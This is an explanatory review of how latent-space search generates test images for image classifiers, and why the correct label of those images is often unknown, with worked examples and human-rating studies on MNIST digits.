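# Label ambiguity and the oracle problem for test inputs found by latent-space search

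## What does latent-space search do, and why is the right label of its output unknown?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers normally measure its quality on a test set, a collection of human-labelled pictures that were not used in training. A test set covers only some of the kinds of pictures the classifier will be given in use, and labelling more is expensive. Software-testing researchers have therefore built test input generators, programs that make new pictures and look for ones the classifier gets wrong.

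Many of these generators work by latent-space search. They use a generative model, a network that turns vectors of numbers into images, and search the space of those vectors, called the latent space. The search starts from a seed, an image or vector whose label the tester takes as known and which the classifier under test gets right. It then changes the vector repeatedly, guided by the classifier's output, until the decoded image is misclassified or lies close to the point where the classifier's answer would change. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared two ways of restricting the latent vectors on three image datasets and judged the results by validity, diversity and fault detection.

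The pictures such a search produces are unlabelled, but a tester needs to know the right label to call the classifier's answer an error. The search may have changed a picture so much that the classifier's new answer is correct, or that no answer is clearly right.

### What a classifier returns

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, z₁ to zₙ. The softmax function turns these into positive scores that add up to 1:

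pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score. For a clear handwritten 8, a digit classifier will typically score the class 8 near 1 and the other nine digits near 0. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) mapped the outputs of a small digit classifier over the area between the 8s and the 9s, and found a zone where both classes score about 0.5. The classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores are exactly equal.

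The scores describe one trained network and are not the probability that each label is correct. A second network trained on the same pictures would return somewhat different scores. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use the more careful phrase "surrogate confidence score".

The scores also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and the network gives an answer for any image with the right dimensions. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts a square-root function, which can raise an error when given a negative number, with a classifier of animal photographs, which will return the name of an animal for a picture of a car.

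### From a latent vector to an image

A generative model approximates the distribution that a finite sample of pictures came from, so that it can produce new pictures of the same kind. Testers have mainly used three types.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into the means and variances of a normal distribution in latent space, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that distribution. Training adjusts both networks to reduce both the difference between the original and rebuilt images and the distance between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. Reducing that distance and drawing the vector at random tend to make the latent space smooth, so that neighbouring vectors decode to similar images. A tester can also use the encoder to convert a labelled image from the test set into a vector and start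 the search there.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns a random vector into an image and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The two networks are trained against each other. A basic GAN has no encoder, so a search usually starts from a random vector. Conditional GANs also take a class label, which testers use as the label of the seed. StyleGAN, a later design, first converts the random vector into an intermediate vector with several layers. According to *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), the early layers in StyleGAN2 mostly control overall shape, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. A tester can therefore blend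 the shape of one image with the colours of another.

Diffusion models generate an image by gradually removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds noise to each example step by step until almost nothing else remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as refining coarse structure into fine detail. Maryam and colleagues built a test generator that uses Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a latent vector under the guidance of a text prompt and then uses a decoder to convert the final vector into pixels. The test generator perturbs the noisy vector at the start of this process.

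Testers search among such vectors rather than directly among pixels because hardly any arrangement of pixels is a picture of anything. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has 256 possible levels. That format allows 256 to the power 784 images, a number with 1,889 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, ran the same kind of search in both spaces. They searched for an image with a chosen degree of surprise, measured by how far the classifier's internal activations departed from those on the training data. Random changes to pixels and to a VAE's latent vector reached the goal about equally well, but the pixel search ended in noise with no overall structure, while the latent search ended in something that looked like a digit. They judged this by eye from example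 pictures, which is enough to show the difference in kind but is weak evidence about how often it happens.

Only some models have a latent space with fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, though testers often give its smaller size as a further reason to search there. MNIST images have 784 pixels. Maryam and colleagues used a GAN with 100 latent dimensions and a VAE with 400 for them, but their diffusion model had 16,384. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that the spaces search-based methods explore usually have thousands of dimensions. In all three types of model, a vector within the range seen in training will usually decode to something resembling the training pictures, though a model trained on a limited sample can only approximate the full range of plausible images.

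Searching latent space also allows larger changes than adding faint noise to pixels, which keeps an image close to the original. A small move in latent space can change the slant of a digit, the thickness of its strokes, the pose of an animal or the class of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues decoded points on a straight line between latent vectors, and along one such line a 1 turns into a 5. The generator does not indicate where on that line the class changes.

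### The oracle problem

Software testers had trouble checking outputs long before they tested neural networks. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. The oracle for a program that squares a number is a line of arithmetic, and for many other programs a crash is enough evidence that something went wrong. The oracle problem arises when testers have neither a simple way to compute the correct output nor an obvious sign of failure. Barr and colleagues observe that decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically did little to solve this problem, because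 generating an input does not determine what the output should be. The last resort is for a person to check each case, which takes time and money.

For an image classifier, nobody can write down a rule that states which arrays of pixels are a 9, which is why developers train a network, and the network does not crash on a bad input. People have already labeled the pictures in a test set, but a newly generated picture has no stored label. Most test generators assume that the search changes the seed so little that its known label still applies. They use that label as the expected one and report any other prediction as a failure.

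That assumption is fairly safe when the change only adds faint noise to a 9, but less safe when it alters the digit's shape. Duan and colleagues count a changed prediction as fault-revealing, but they describe it as a sign that the classifier's decisions are too sensitive rather than as a definite error about what the image shows.

Barr and colleagues describe a hypothetical ground-truth oracle that always gives the right verdict, though they admit that nobody can have one except in trivial cases. They call a practical oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The rule that the label stays the same can be both unsound and incomplete. Suppose the search turns a 9 into a 4. If the classifier answers 4, the rule rejects a correct answer and the study reports a failure that never happened. If the classifier still answers 9, the rule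 accepts a wrong answer and the search misses a real error. Checking the reported failures can reveal only the first kind of mistake, because the second is never reported.

### Four outcomes for one digit

A search might start from a handwritten 9 that the classifier labels correctly and end with an image that the classifier labels as a 4. The expected label is 9, so the result is reported as a failure. Whether the classifier is actually wrong depends on what the final image looks like.

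Anyone who looks at the picture may still see a 9, perhaps with a heavier stroke or an unusual slant. In that case the search has preserved the label and the classifier's answer of 4 is wrong, so the picture is the kind of input the search is meant to find.

Alternatively, the search may have opened the loop at the top and straightened the strokes, so that people now read a 4. The image is valid, in the sense that it clearly shows a digit, but its label has changed and the classifier's answer is right. Riccio and Tonella give an example from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The search began with a 5 and produced a convincing house number that human raters read as a 1. If the classifier had answered 7, it would have made a real error, but only a new human label could show that, because the study compares the answer with 5.

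The search can also produce an ambiguous image, such as a 9 whose loop has almost opened. Some people would call it a 4 and others a 9, and one person might hesitate between them. Kang and colleagues show such an image, which they found by searching for the latent vector closest to the original at which the classifier's prediction changed. They write that it is not clear whether the digit is a 4 or a 9, and either label is defensible.

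Finally, the strokes may have broken up into marks that nobody takes for a digit. The classifier had to return one of its ten classes, and none would have been correct. Testers might wish the system could reject such an image, but they can learn little from it about how well the classifier distinguishes a 9 from a 4.

The classifier has clearly made an error only on the intact 9. All four cases have the same prediction and the same expected label, so they look the same in the study's automatic record.

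### Valid, realistic and ambiguous

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". For a digit classifier, the input domain is handwritten digits. The label need not match the seed's, so they measure label preservation separately, as the share of valid images that raters still assign to the seed's class.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) bases its definition of true ambiguity on P(c | x), the probability that an input x belongs to class c according to the ground truth, not a classifier. An input is truly ambiguous when at least two classes have a probability above zero, and only then. Even an ideal expert with perfect knowledge of the subject could not decide which class is right, because the picture lacks the necessary information. One of the paper's examples is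 an ultrasound image of a familiar type that does not show enough to settle whether the patient has cancer. More training would not help the expert or the network with that image. By contrast, P(c | x) is zero for every class if the input is invalid, and zero for the recorded label if the input is mislabelled.

The two definitions partly conflict. If a person must be confident for an image to be valid, then many ambiguous images are invalid, because they leave people unsure. But an image with a probability of 0.99 of being a 9 and 0.01 of being a 4 also meets the formal condition for ambiguity, and most people would label it confidently, so it would still be valid. The condition sets no minimum for the second probability, so anyone who applies it to real pictures has to choose one.

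Surveys complicate this further because their questions are usually simpler than the definition requires. Riccio and Tonella asked two raters to label each image as one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit", but did not ask how confident they were. An image counted as valid if both raters assigned it to a class within the domain, so by the wording of that rule, an image that one rater calls a 4 and the other a 9 is valid. A rater torn between the two must still pick an option, and "Not a handwritten digit" is the wrong one for a figure that is certainly a 4 or a 9. Maryam and colleagues used the same kind of question. The table shows how this affects the four versions of the altered 9.

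| What the image has become | Ground-truth probabilities | By Riccio and Tonella's definition | In a survey that asks only for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a 9 | 9 certain | Valid | Valid |
| Now a 4 | 4 certain | Valid | Valid |
| Between 4 and 9 | Both above zero | Often invalid | Usually valid |
| No digit at all | Zero for every digit | Invalid | Invalid |

Even if raters in such a survey judge a high share of images valid, many of those images could therefore be ambiguous. A valid rating shows that the rater recognised a digit, but the rater may not have been able to tell which digit it was.

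Some researchers use "valid" in another sense. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) treats an input as valid if it is sufficiently probable under a model of the training data. Weiss and colleagues point out that an input can be invalid in this sense and still clearly belong to one class. An ordinary 9 on a grey background could be an example if all the training digits had black backgrounds. The human sense of "valid" is the relevant one for deciding whether the classifier made a mistake, because the correct label for that image is still 9.

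Realism is another separate property. Riccio and Tonella note that a digitally altered photograph of a dog may look artificial and still be recognisable as a dog, so it is valid without being realistic. A realistic image can also have an ambiguous label. Many people write a 4 that could pass for a 9, and a faithful generator of handwriting should produce some of these. Better generative models can therefore make images more realistic without making their labels more certain.

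### The classifier's boundary and people's boundary

Two boundaries separate the 4s from the 9s. The decision boundary is specific to a classifier and moves when someone retrains the network. The human class boundary is the region where people's labels change from one digit to the other, and retraining doesn't affect it. It is more a zone than a line because people disagree with one another.

An input on the classifier's border need not lie on the border for people. Weiss and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier and picked out the 300 of the 10,000 test images on which its scores were most evenly spread. They inspected these by hand and selected only 18 as potentially ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not proper digits, and others were clear digits that were difficult for this classifier. The selection was subjective, as they acknowledge, and the images came from an existing dataset,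 not a search. Still, the result shows that a classifier's scores can be evenly spread on an image that is clear to people.

Researchers describe images from the zone between two classes differently. Kang and colleagues expected their boundary images to be unclear even to humans, and described the results as semantically "in between". Duan and colleagues looked at the area where 8 and 9 both score about 0.5, and suggest that many of the decoded images remain plausible and keep their meaning while the predictions become unstable. Either description may be right for a given image. We cannot tell which from the scores, because an even split is a fact about the network, or from plausibility, because an ambiguous digit can look entirely plausible.

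Weiss and colleagues sketch a space of valid inputs in which a band of ambiguous images separates two classes. Where a poorly trained classifier's decision boundary lies outside the band, the images between the boundary and the band are unambiguous but misclassified, and adding them to the training data should improve the classifier. The same improvement can't be expected from images inside the band. As training improves, the boundary should move into the band, so a search that targets a good classifier's boundary is then heading for images that people can't label with confidence either.

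## Why does the search end up between two classes?

A latent-space search compares the classifier's scores for two classes and usually stops where they cross, so it ends near the classifier's decision boundary, whatever the picture looks like by then. If people's labels change at about the same place, people can't label the picture with confidence either. How often that happens depends on how the search moves and how good the classifier is.

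### What the search measures

Maryam and colleagues' test generator uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of candidates, discards the worst, and makes new ones by recombining and altering the rest. Each candidate is a latent vector. The search first decodes the seed vector into an image and runs the classifier under test on it. If the classifier gets the image wrong, the search ends, because the aim is to find a change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Otherwise, the search makes 25 randomly altered copies of the seed vector and runs for up to 250 rounds.

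In each round, the generative model decodes the 25 vectors and the classifier scores the images. Every image x then receives a fitness:

fitness(x) = pₑ(x) − max pᵢ(x), with i ≠ e

Here e is the expected class, pₑ(x) is its softmax score, and the maximum runs over all the other classes. Lower fitness is better for the search. Suppose the seed is a clear 5 that scores 0.97 for the class 5 and 0.02 for the class 6. Its fitness is 0.95. An altered version with scores of 0.55 and 0.43 has a fitness of 0.12. Another with scores of 0.48 and 0.51 has a fitness of −0.03, and the classifier predicts a 6. When the fitness is zero, the expected class ties with its strongest rival and the input lies on the decision boundary.

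As soon as any image has a negative fitness, the search stops and returns the one with the lowest value. If there is none, it keeps the ten best vectors and makes 15 new ones. For each new vector it picks two of the ten at random, cuts them at a random point, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then adds noise:

z_new = z + δ·ε

In this formula, z is the recombined vector, ε contains one random number from a standard normal distribution for each latent dimension, and δ is the step size. Finally, the search moves any value outside the range seen in the generative model's training to the nearest edge of that range.

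The step size, δ, doubles if the best fitness is the same as in the previous round and returns to its starting value once the best fitness changes. Maryam and colleagues tried two starting values, a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the range of the latent values. Ten stalled rounds in a row would multiply the step by 1,024, making the larger one about as wide as the whole range. Such streaks may be rare, because any improvement, however small, resets the step. With a VAE on MNIST, the search changed the classifier's prediction for only 4 of 99 seeds with the smaller starting step, and for all 99 with the larger. The classifier was over 99% accurate, and its prediction mostly stayed the same when the vectors moved only a little.

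The fitness has no term for whether a person would still call the image a 5, or for how far the image has moved from the seed. The score for the class 5 can fall because the classifier responds wrongly to a harmless change, such as a thicker stroke. It can also fall because the lower curve of the digit is closing into a loop, turning the 5 into a 6. Both changes lower the fitness, although in the second case the classifier is responding correctly. If a classifier read every clear digit correctly, the search could succeed only by turning the digit into another one, making it ambiguous, or breaking it up. Any image with a negative fitness that was still recognisable as a digit would then be either a different digit or an ambiguous one.

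The conditional GAN's class label and Stable Diffusion's prompt, which names the class, both keep the image in its class to some extent. The search never checks whether the image still belongs to that class. Maryam and colleagues asked human raters to judge this after the search had finished.

The search stops at the first negative fitness value, so the image it returns will often be only just past the tie between two classes, unless a large step has carried it further. If the search kept lowering the fitness towards −1, it would look for images that the classifier confidently assigns to another class.

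### Searching for a tie on purpose

Some tools deliberately search for inputs that the classifier scores equally for two classes. Testers of ordinary software have long tried values at the edges of the permitted range, where bugs are most likely to show. Weißl and colleagues give the example of a function that adds two integers. For each integer, the tester tries the smallest and largest permitted values, their neighbours and an ordinary value, which makes 25 combinations. The range is in the specification, and the tester can calculate the right sum for every combination. Nobody has specified where the 5s end and the 6s begin, so testers of image classifiers look for inputs where the network's own scores balance. Merabishvili and colleagues likewise define test generation as a search for such inputs. Unlike the integer sums, these inputs don't come with known right answers.

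Weißl and colleagues' tool, Mimicry, samples a latent vector of a chosen class from a StyleGAN and checks that the classifier assigns the decoded image to that class. It then looks up the class with the second-highest score. For a 5 this might be the 6. The StyleGAN generates an example of a 6, and Mimicry blends the two latent vectors:

w′ = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w_g

The vector w₀ belongs to the 5 and w_g to the 6. The weight κ can differ from layer to layer. The result is the original 5 if κ is 1 in every layer and the 6 if κ is 0 in every layer.

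An optimiser then looks for the weights that minimise two quantities, using up to 15,000 classifier predictions for each picture. The first measures how unequal the two scores are. With a single target class it is

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ is the score for the seed's class and p₂ the score for the target class. Its value is 0.8 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for a tie. The denominator favours images on which these two classes take most of the total score. A gap of 0.1 counts as 0.2 if the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, but only as 0.11 if they are 0.5 and 0.4. The second quantity is low when a set of weights differs from those the search has already found, which keeps the results varied. It compares the weights and ignores the images. The target class can also change along the way if the boundary with another class turns out to be closer.

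Weißl and colleagues aim to find inputs that are "ambiguous in prediction", and they grade the tool by how close two classes' scores come to 0.5 each, so a perfect result is an exact tie. Actual results may fall on either side of the tie, so the classifier may still label them correctly. On MNIST, the seed's class was always among the top two at the end of the search.

Blending makes it likely that people can't decide either. If they see a 5 at one end of the path and a 6 at the other, their labels have to change somewhere in between. Duan and colleagues also steer each seed towards other classes, using reference points from those classes. They found that many of the resulting images stayed close to their seeds in a representation space, though an image can stay close and still lose its label. Maryam and colleagues' search has no second endpoint, but it probably also drifts towards another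 class, because its fitness function subtracts only the highest score among the other classes. For many seeds, that score will belong to the digit the seed most resembles.

### A path from a 5 to a 6

An invented example shows how the same search can find a genuine error, an ambiguous picture or no error at all. Let t be the position along a path of images from a clear 5 at t = 0 to a clear 6 at t = 1, and suppose that the share of people who call the image a 6 is

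h(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(t − 0.5)))

This share is almost zero at the start, one half in the middle and almost one at the end. We call an image ambiguous if at least a fifth of people choose the less popular label, which is the case from t = 0.43 to t = 0.57. The steepness of the curve and the threshold of a fifth are arbitrary.

The classifier's output changes from 5 to 6 at one point on the path. A search stops just after crossing that point, whether it starts from the 5 or the 6. The table gives the result for three classifiers.

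| Classifier's answer changes at | People who say 6 there | Failure reported from the 5 | Failure reported from the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.30 | 2% | Genuine error | Nearly everyone sees a 5, as the classifier does |
| t = 0.48 | 40% | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| t = 0.60 | 88% | Most people see a 6, as the classifier does | Genuine error |

As the picture changes from the 5 towards a 6, the first classifier calls it a 6 when hardly anyone would. The second switches to 6 when 60% of people give the expected label, 5, and 40% say 6, so neither answer is clearly wrong. The third switches when 88% of people also say 6, so the study reports a failure when the classifier has begun to answer correctly.

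The third classifier did make mistakes earlier on this path. Between 0.57 and 0.60, it still labelled pictures as 5 that most people would call a 6. The search did not report them because 5 was the expected label, but a search from the other end would have found them. When a boundary is misplaced, the end from which the search starts therefore determines whether it finds a genuine error or produces a false report.

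A large step can also carry the search past an error. Suppose the first classifier's search has reached t = 0.28 and its next step is 0.17. It lands at 0.45, where 27% of people say 6. The search has skipped the clear errors between 0.30 and 0.43 and returns an ambiguous picture.

Real latent spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a decision boundary can be close to a seed in one direction and far from it in another. Since the search stops at the first crossing it finds, it should favour directions where the boundary is close and people are more likely to still see a 5. The search may therefore find some genuine errors even in a classifier that is right along most paths. A path can also run through a third class. Weiss and colleagues show the latent space of an ordinary VAE in which the line from the 0s to the 7s passes through the 4s.

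### What happens as classifiers improve

The path from 5 to 6 gives a numerical example of Weiss and colleagues' sketch of the valid inputs, which they offer only as an illustration of what may happen in practice. The band of ambiguous images begins at 0.43. If the classifier's answer changes at 0.30, the images between 0.30 and 0.43 are clear errors, a stretch of 0.13. If it changes at 0.40, the stretch is only 0.03, and if it changes inside the band, there are no clear errors. A better classifier therefore leaves fewer clear errors for the search to find, and a larger share of the inputs the search reports will be ambiguous.

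Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, tested a similar idea. They expected a good classifier to misread a 5 only once the digit had become unrecognisable or could pass for another, such as a 6. They trained the same network twice on the same 60,000 MNIST digits, changing only the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the network. One version reached 99.11% accuracy on the test set and the other 84.34%.

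Their tool, DeepJanus, converts a digit into vector graphics, which describe the strokes as smooth curves, instead of searching a latent space. It shifts the points that control those curves, then turns the result back into pixels. Like Maryam and colleagues' search, it relies on the difference between the expected class's score and the highest other score. It looks for pairs of similar digits where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong, and it favours pairs unlike those it has already found.

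For each classifier, Riccio and Tonella took 90 of the misclassified images, nine for each digit, and showed each image to one crowdworker, who named the digit and rated their confidence from −2 (not at all confident) to 2 (very confident).

| | Classifier with 99.11% accuracy | Classifier with 84.34% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater named the seed's digit | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Rater named another digit | 21 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
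| Mean confidence when naming the seed's digit | 0.46 | 1.52 |

A difference in counts this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). Riccio and Tonella call the images in the second row invalid. The raters had to choose one of the ten digits, so that row can include ambiguous images and scribbles as well as digits that had clearly changed into others.

The confidence ratings are more informative about ambiguity than the counts. Each image had only one rater, so the counts cannot show disagreement. An image that half of all people would call a 5 has an even chance of being counted in the first row. A confidence rating of 0 meant borderline and 1 meant quite confident, so the raters were often unsure about the better classifier's images even when they gave the expected label.

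Other crowdworkers saw pairs of images, one from each classifier, and chose the one that was easier to recognise. Two people judged each pair. When they agreed, they chose the weaker classifier's image in 77 of 81 cases. Riccio and Tonella found the same pattern without human raters, using a simulated car steered by a neural network. They counted a road as valid if its bends met American highway guidelines. The well-trained network left its lane on 142 of the roads that DeepJanus found, and only one of those roads was valid. For a poorly trained network, 56 of 229 were valid.

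The digit study compares only two classifiers, one of which was deliberately made poor. The better one makes about one eighteenth as many errors on the test set, yet the share of reported failures that kept the expected label was only 14 percentage points lower, at 77% compared with 91% for the poor one. The search looks for the decision boundary and reports a failure wherever it finds it, so this share depends on where the boundary lies and is a poor measure of how often the classifier is wrong in normal use. Even at 99% accuracy, the better classifier misread many shapes that a person could still name, if hesitantly.

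Shifting control points can distort a digit into something nobody would write, while a generative model will more often produce a convincing digit of some kind. A latent-space search may therefore end at a different digit more often than a search over control points. In Weißl and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, raters saw the target class far more often in Mimicry's images than in DeepJanus's.

### Do people disagree where a network does?

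Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) approached the problem from psychology in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They wanted images that different people read differently, and expected to find them at the decision boundaries of neural networks. They trained a diffusion model on MNIST and steered it towards images that either got equal scores for two digits from a single classifier or got confident but conflicting answers from two classifiers, such as a 3 from one and a 7 from the other. They used another network, trained on people's answers to the question "Is this image a digit?", to remove images that didn't look like digits.

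Four hundred people then named the digits. Excluding the 154 who did badly on easy check images left 116,715 answers for 19,943 pictures, about six per picture. People gave different labels to somewhat more than half of the pictures and agreed, or nearly agreed, on the rest.

Six answers are too few to classify a single picture reliably. If one person in ten would read a picture differently, six people will still all agree 53% of the time. But one careless click is enough to produce a disagreement, and participants could get up to 30% of the check images wrong and stay in the study. Carelessness is still unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because people also took longer over the pictures they disagreed about (a rank correlation of 0.55).

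The success rate varied greatly with the pair of digits. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as a success if the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. More than 35% of the pictures succeeded for 1 and 7, for 1 and 2, and for 4 and 9, but fewer than 3% did for 1 and 8, for 2 and 9, and for 7 and 8. Kang and colleagues had already remarked that it is hard to draw a 3 that looks like a 4, and they proposed using the search's success rate for each pair of classes to find the pairs that a classifier is at risk of confusing. If hardly any picture divides people between a 7 and an 8, then a reported failure between those two digits is less likely to be ambiguous between them. It may be a genuine error, or the picture may have turned into something else.

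Wei and colleagues' comparison of five classifiers somewhat supports the idea that better classifiers lead to more ambiguous pictures. When they steered towards a tie in a single classifier, the most accurate one (98.9% on MNIST) gave the highest success rate and the least accurate one (92.7%) the lowest. Other factors also mattered. When they set two almost equally accurate classifiers (98.2% and 98.3%) against each other, people chose the digit intended for a small convolutional network nearly 60% of the time, but the digit intended for a simpler, fully connected network only about 30% of the time.

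A network's uncertainty was also a poor guide to which of these pictures would divide people. For each picture, Wei and colleagues compared how evenly the small convolutional network spread its scores with how evenly people spread their answers. The rank correlation was 0.08 when the network had been trained on ordinary MNIST labels, and it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The first figure may be low partly because every picture came from some network's boundary, which leaves less variation to correlate.

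Weiss and colleagues' results also support this. They found 18 potentially ambiguous digits among the 300 test images with the most evenly spread scores. That is 6%, far below the share in Wei and colleagues' study, but the images had very different origins. The 300 were real handwriting that happened to give one network trouble, while Wei and colleagues had steered their images towards a boundary and filtered them to look like digits. A latent-space search also builds its images by following a classifier's scores, so its results should be more like Wei and colleagues' images. However, it usually has no such filter, and neither percentage can replace a direct check of its output.

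An ambiguous picture also need not lie on the classifier's boundary. To make ambiguous digits, Weiss and colleagues trained autoencoders on two classes at a time, arranged for a gap between the two groups in latent space, and decoded points from that gap. They then tested four types of classifier trained on ordinary MNIST, with an average accuracy of 97%. The classifiers gave their two highest scores to the two intended digits for only 32% of the pictures. When the researchers added similar ambiguous pictures to the training data, the figure rose to 95%.

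The 32% may be so low partly because the pictures were unlike those the classifiers were trained on, and because the intended labels came from the autoencoders rather than from people. But MNIST gives every digit a single label and contains few ambiguous ones, so ordinary training does little to place a classifier's boundary within the ambiguous band. An accurate classifier's boundary may pass through the band in some places and lie outside it in others, where a search can still find clear errors.

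## How do studies assign a label without asking people?

To avoid having people label every picture a search returns, most studies set the expected label before anyone has seen the final picture. They either start from a labelled picture and assume that the search has not changed its class, or use a conditional generator to produce a picture of a chosen class and take that class as the label.

### Labels inherited from the seed

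Inheriting a label is an old practice in tests that change pixels directly. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, state its logic formally. They write O(x) for the correct label of an image x, t(x, p) for the image after a change p, and d(p) for a test of whether the change is small enough. The tester may reuse the old label if, for every image x,

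d(p) is true ⇒ O(t(x, p)) = O(x)

With pixel noise, t(x, p) is x + p, and d(p) limits the size of p. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, testers typically allow each pixel value to change by at most 16 of 255 levels, or limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to 3. Dunn and colleagues cite pixel changes of length 22 that gave a picture a different true class, so a limit of 3 leaves a good margin. Nobody checks the resulting pictures, but the original label should be wrong only for those that were already very close to the human class boundary.

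Latent-space searches drop the pixel limit but often still assume that a new image keeps its seed's label. Dunn and colleagues compared 1,000 generated seeds with the images their search made from them. Every pair differed by more than both pixel limits, and often at least one pixel value changed by nearly its full range. They argue that this is harmless, because a dog that moves across a lawn changes many pixels and is still a dog. That is true of the dog, but one short stroke can turn a 4 into a 9. The size of the pixel change is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is still correct, and testers need some other reason to trust it.

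Kang and colleagues' tool, SINVAD, relies on distance in latent space instead. It uses a VAE to encode a test picture, such as a 7, as a vector of 400 numbers. It makes the first candidates by adding a random draw from a standard normal distribution to each number, then decodes them and runs the classifier. Each candidate image i receives a fitness, and lower is better:

f(i) = ∞, if the classifier gives i the same class as the seed i₀

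f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)|, otherwise

Here E is the encoder. The search discards every picture that does not change the prediction and, among the rest, favors the one closest to the seed. Only this preference for short distances is meant to keep the picture a 7.

The first steps are large. If the encoded pictures follow the standard normal distribution used as the target in VAE training, two unrelated pictures lie about √(2 × 400) ≈ 28 apart, and each first-round candidate lies about √400 = 20 from the seed. The search begins about 70% as far from the seed as an unrelated picture would be, and later rounds have to bring it closer. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes a later version that also resets randomly chosen numbers in each new candidate to the seed's values, and reports that this makes the search converge much faster.

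### Why a short step can change the digit

Even a vector very close to the seed may decode to a different digit, because SINVAD's VAE learns without labels. Its training compares pictures pixel by pixel, so a 4 with a nearly closed top and a 9 tend to get similar vectors. The smoothing that makes the latent space easy to search also leaves little empty space between classes, so some 4s lie right beside some 9s.

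The label can even be lost before the search starts, because the decoder only approximates the original picture. Kang and colleagues encoded and decoded an unusual 7 with VAEs of different types and sizes, and some with the smallest latent spaces returned a 3, a 9 or a 4. Ordinary digits usually kept their labels even in small latent spaces, but the problem is much greater for photographs. On ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a classifier was right on 67.4% of the original pictures. Its accuracy fell to 59.5% after an advanced VAE had encoded and decoded them, and to 32.6% with a simple one. The classifier may have misread some pictures because of blurring that left them clear to people, so the drop is not a direct measure of lost labels.

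Maryam and colleagues had the same problem when they used VAEs to prepare seeds from labelled test pictures. After decoding, the classifiers recognised 99 of 100 MNIST digits, 66 of 100 house numbers and only 14 of 100 ImageNet teddy bears. They recognised 39 of 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, although the classifier's usual accuracy there was 86%. Dropping the seeds that the classifier gets wrong should remove most of the pictures that decoding has spoiled, but it also removes genuine errors, where the classifier misreads a clear picture.

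### What people saw in SINVAD's pictures

Kang, Feldt and Yoo's 2024 study also includes a large survey to find out whether SINVAD searches among pictures that make sense to people. They took 100 digits from MNIST as seeds and ran SINVAD on each until it returned a picture near the decision boundary between the seed's class and another class, the target. They then used two established methods that change pixels directly, FGSM and C&W, to move the same seeds to the same boundaries. They repeated this with 100 handwritten letters.

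About 300 people per dataset each judged 33 pictures, so every generated picture received about 30 judgements. Participants scored each picture from 1 to 5 for its resemblance to the seed's class and again for its resemblance to the target class. The researchers combined the two scores:

confusion = 5 − |target score − seed score|

A picture of a clear 7 that scores 5 as a 7 and 1 as a 9 has a confusion of 1, while one that scores 3 as each digit has a confusion of 5.

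SINVAD's picture was the most confusing of the four versions (the real seed and three generated pictures) in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters, compared with 25% expected by chance. The average difference was modest. Compared with FGSM, the next most confusing method, the effect sizes (Cliff's delta) were 0.26 and 0.30, which means a randomly chosen SINVAD score beats a randomly chosen FGSM score about 63% to 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Participants also took longer over SINVAD's digits than over real ones (7.2 seconds compared with 6.1).

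To check that SINVAD had not just produced scribbles, Kang and colleagues added the two resemblance scores. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for real ones, which rules out pure noise, since noise should score about 1 for each class. However, the sum can't distinguish a half-recognisable picture from a perfectly clear digit, because scores of 3 and 3 give the same total as 5 and 1.

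Kang and colleagues conclude that SINVAD's search space matches human perception better than pixel space does, and their survey supports this. But the survey also weakens the case for giving generated pictures their seed's label. The gap between the seed score and the target score was closer to zero for SINVAD than for the two pixel methods, so people saw less of the seed's class in SINVAD's pictures. Participants were not asked to name the digit, so the survey does not show what share of pictures kept their label. It also could not detect a 7 that had become a 4 as the search moved it toward the border with the 9s.

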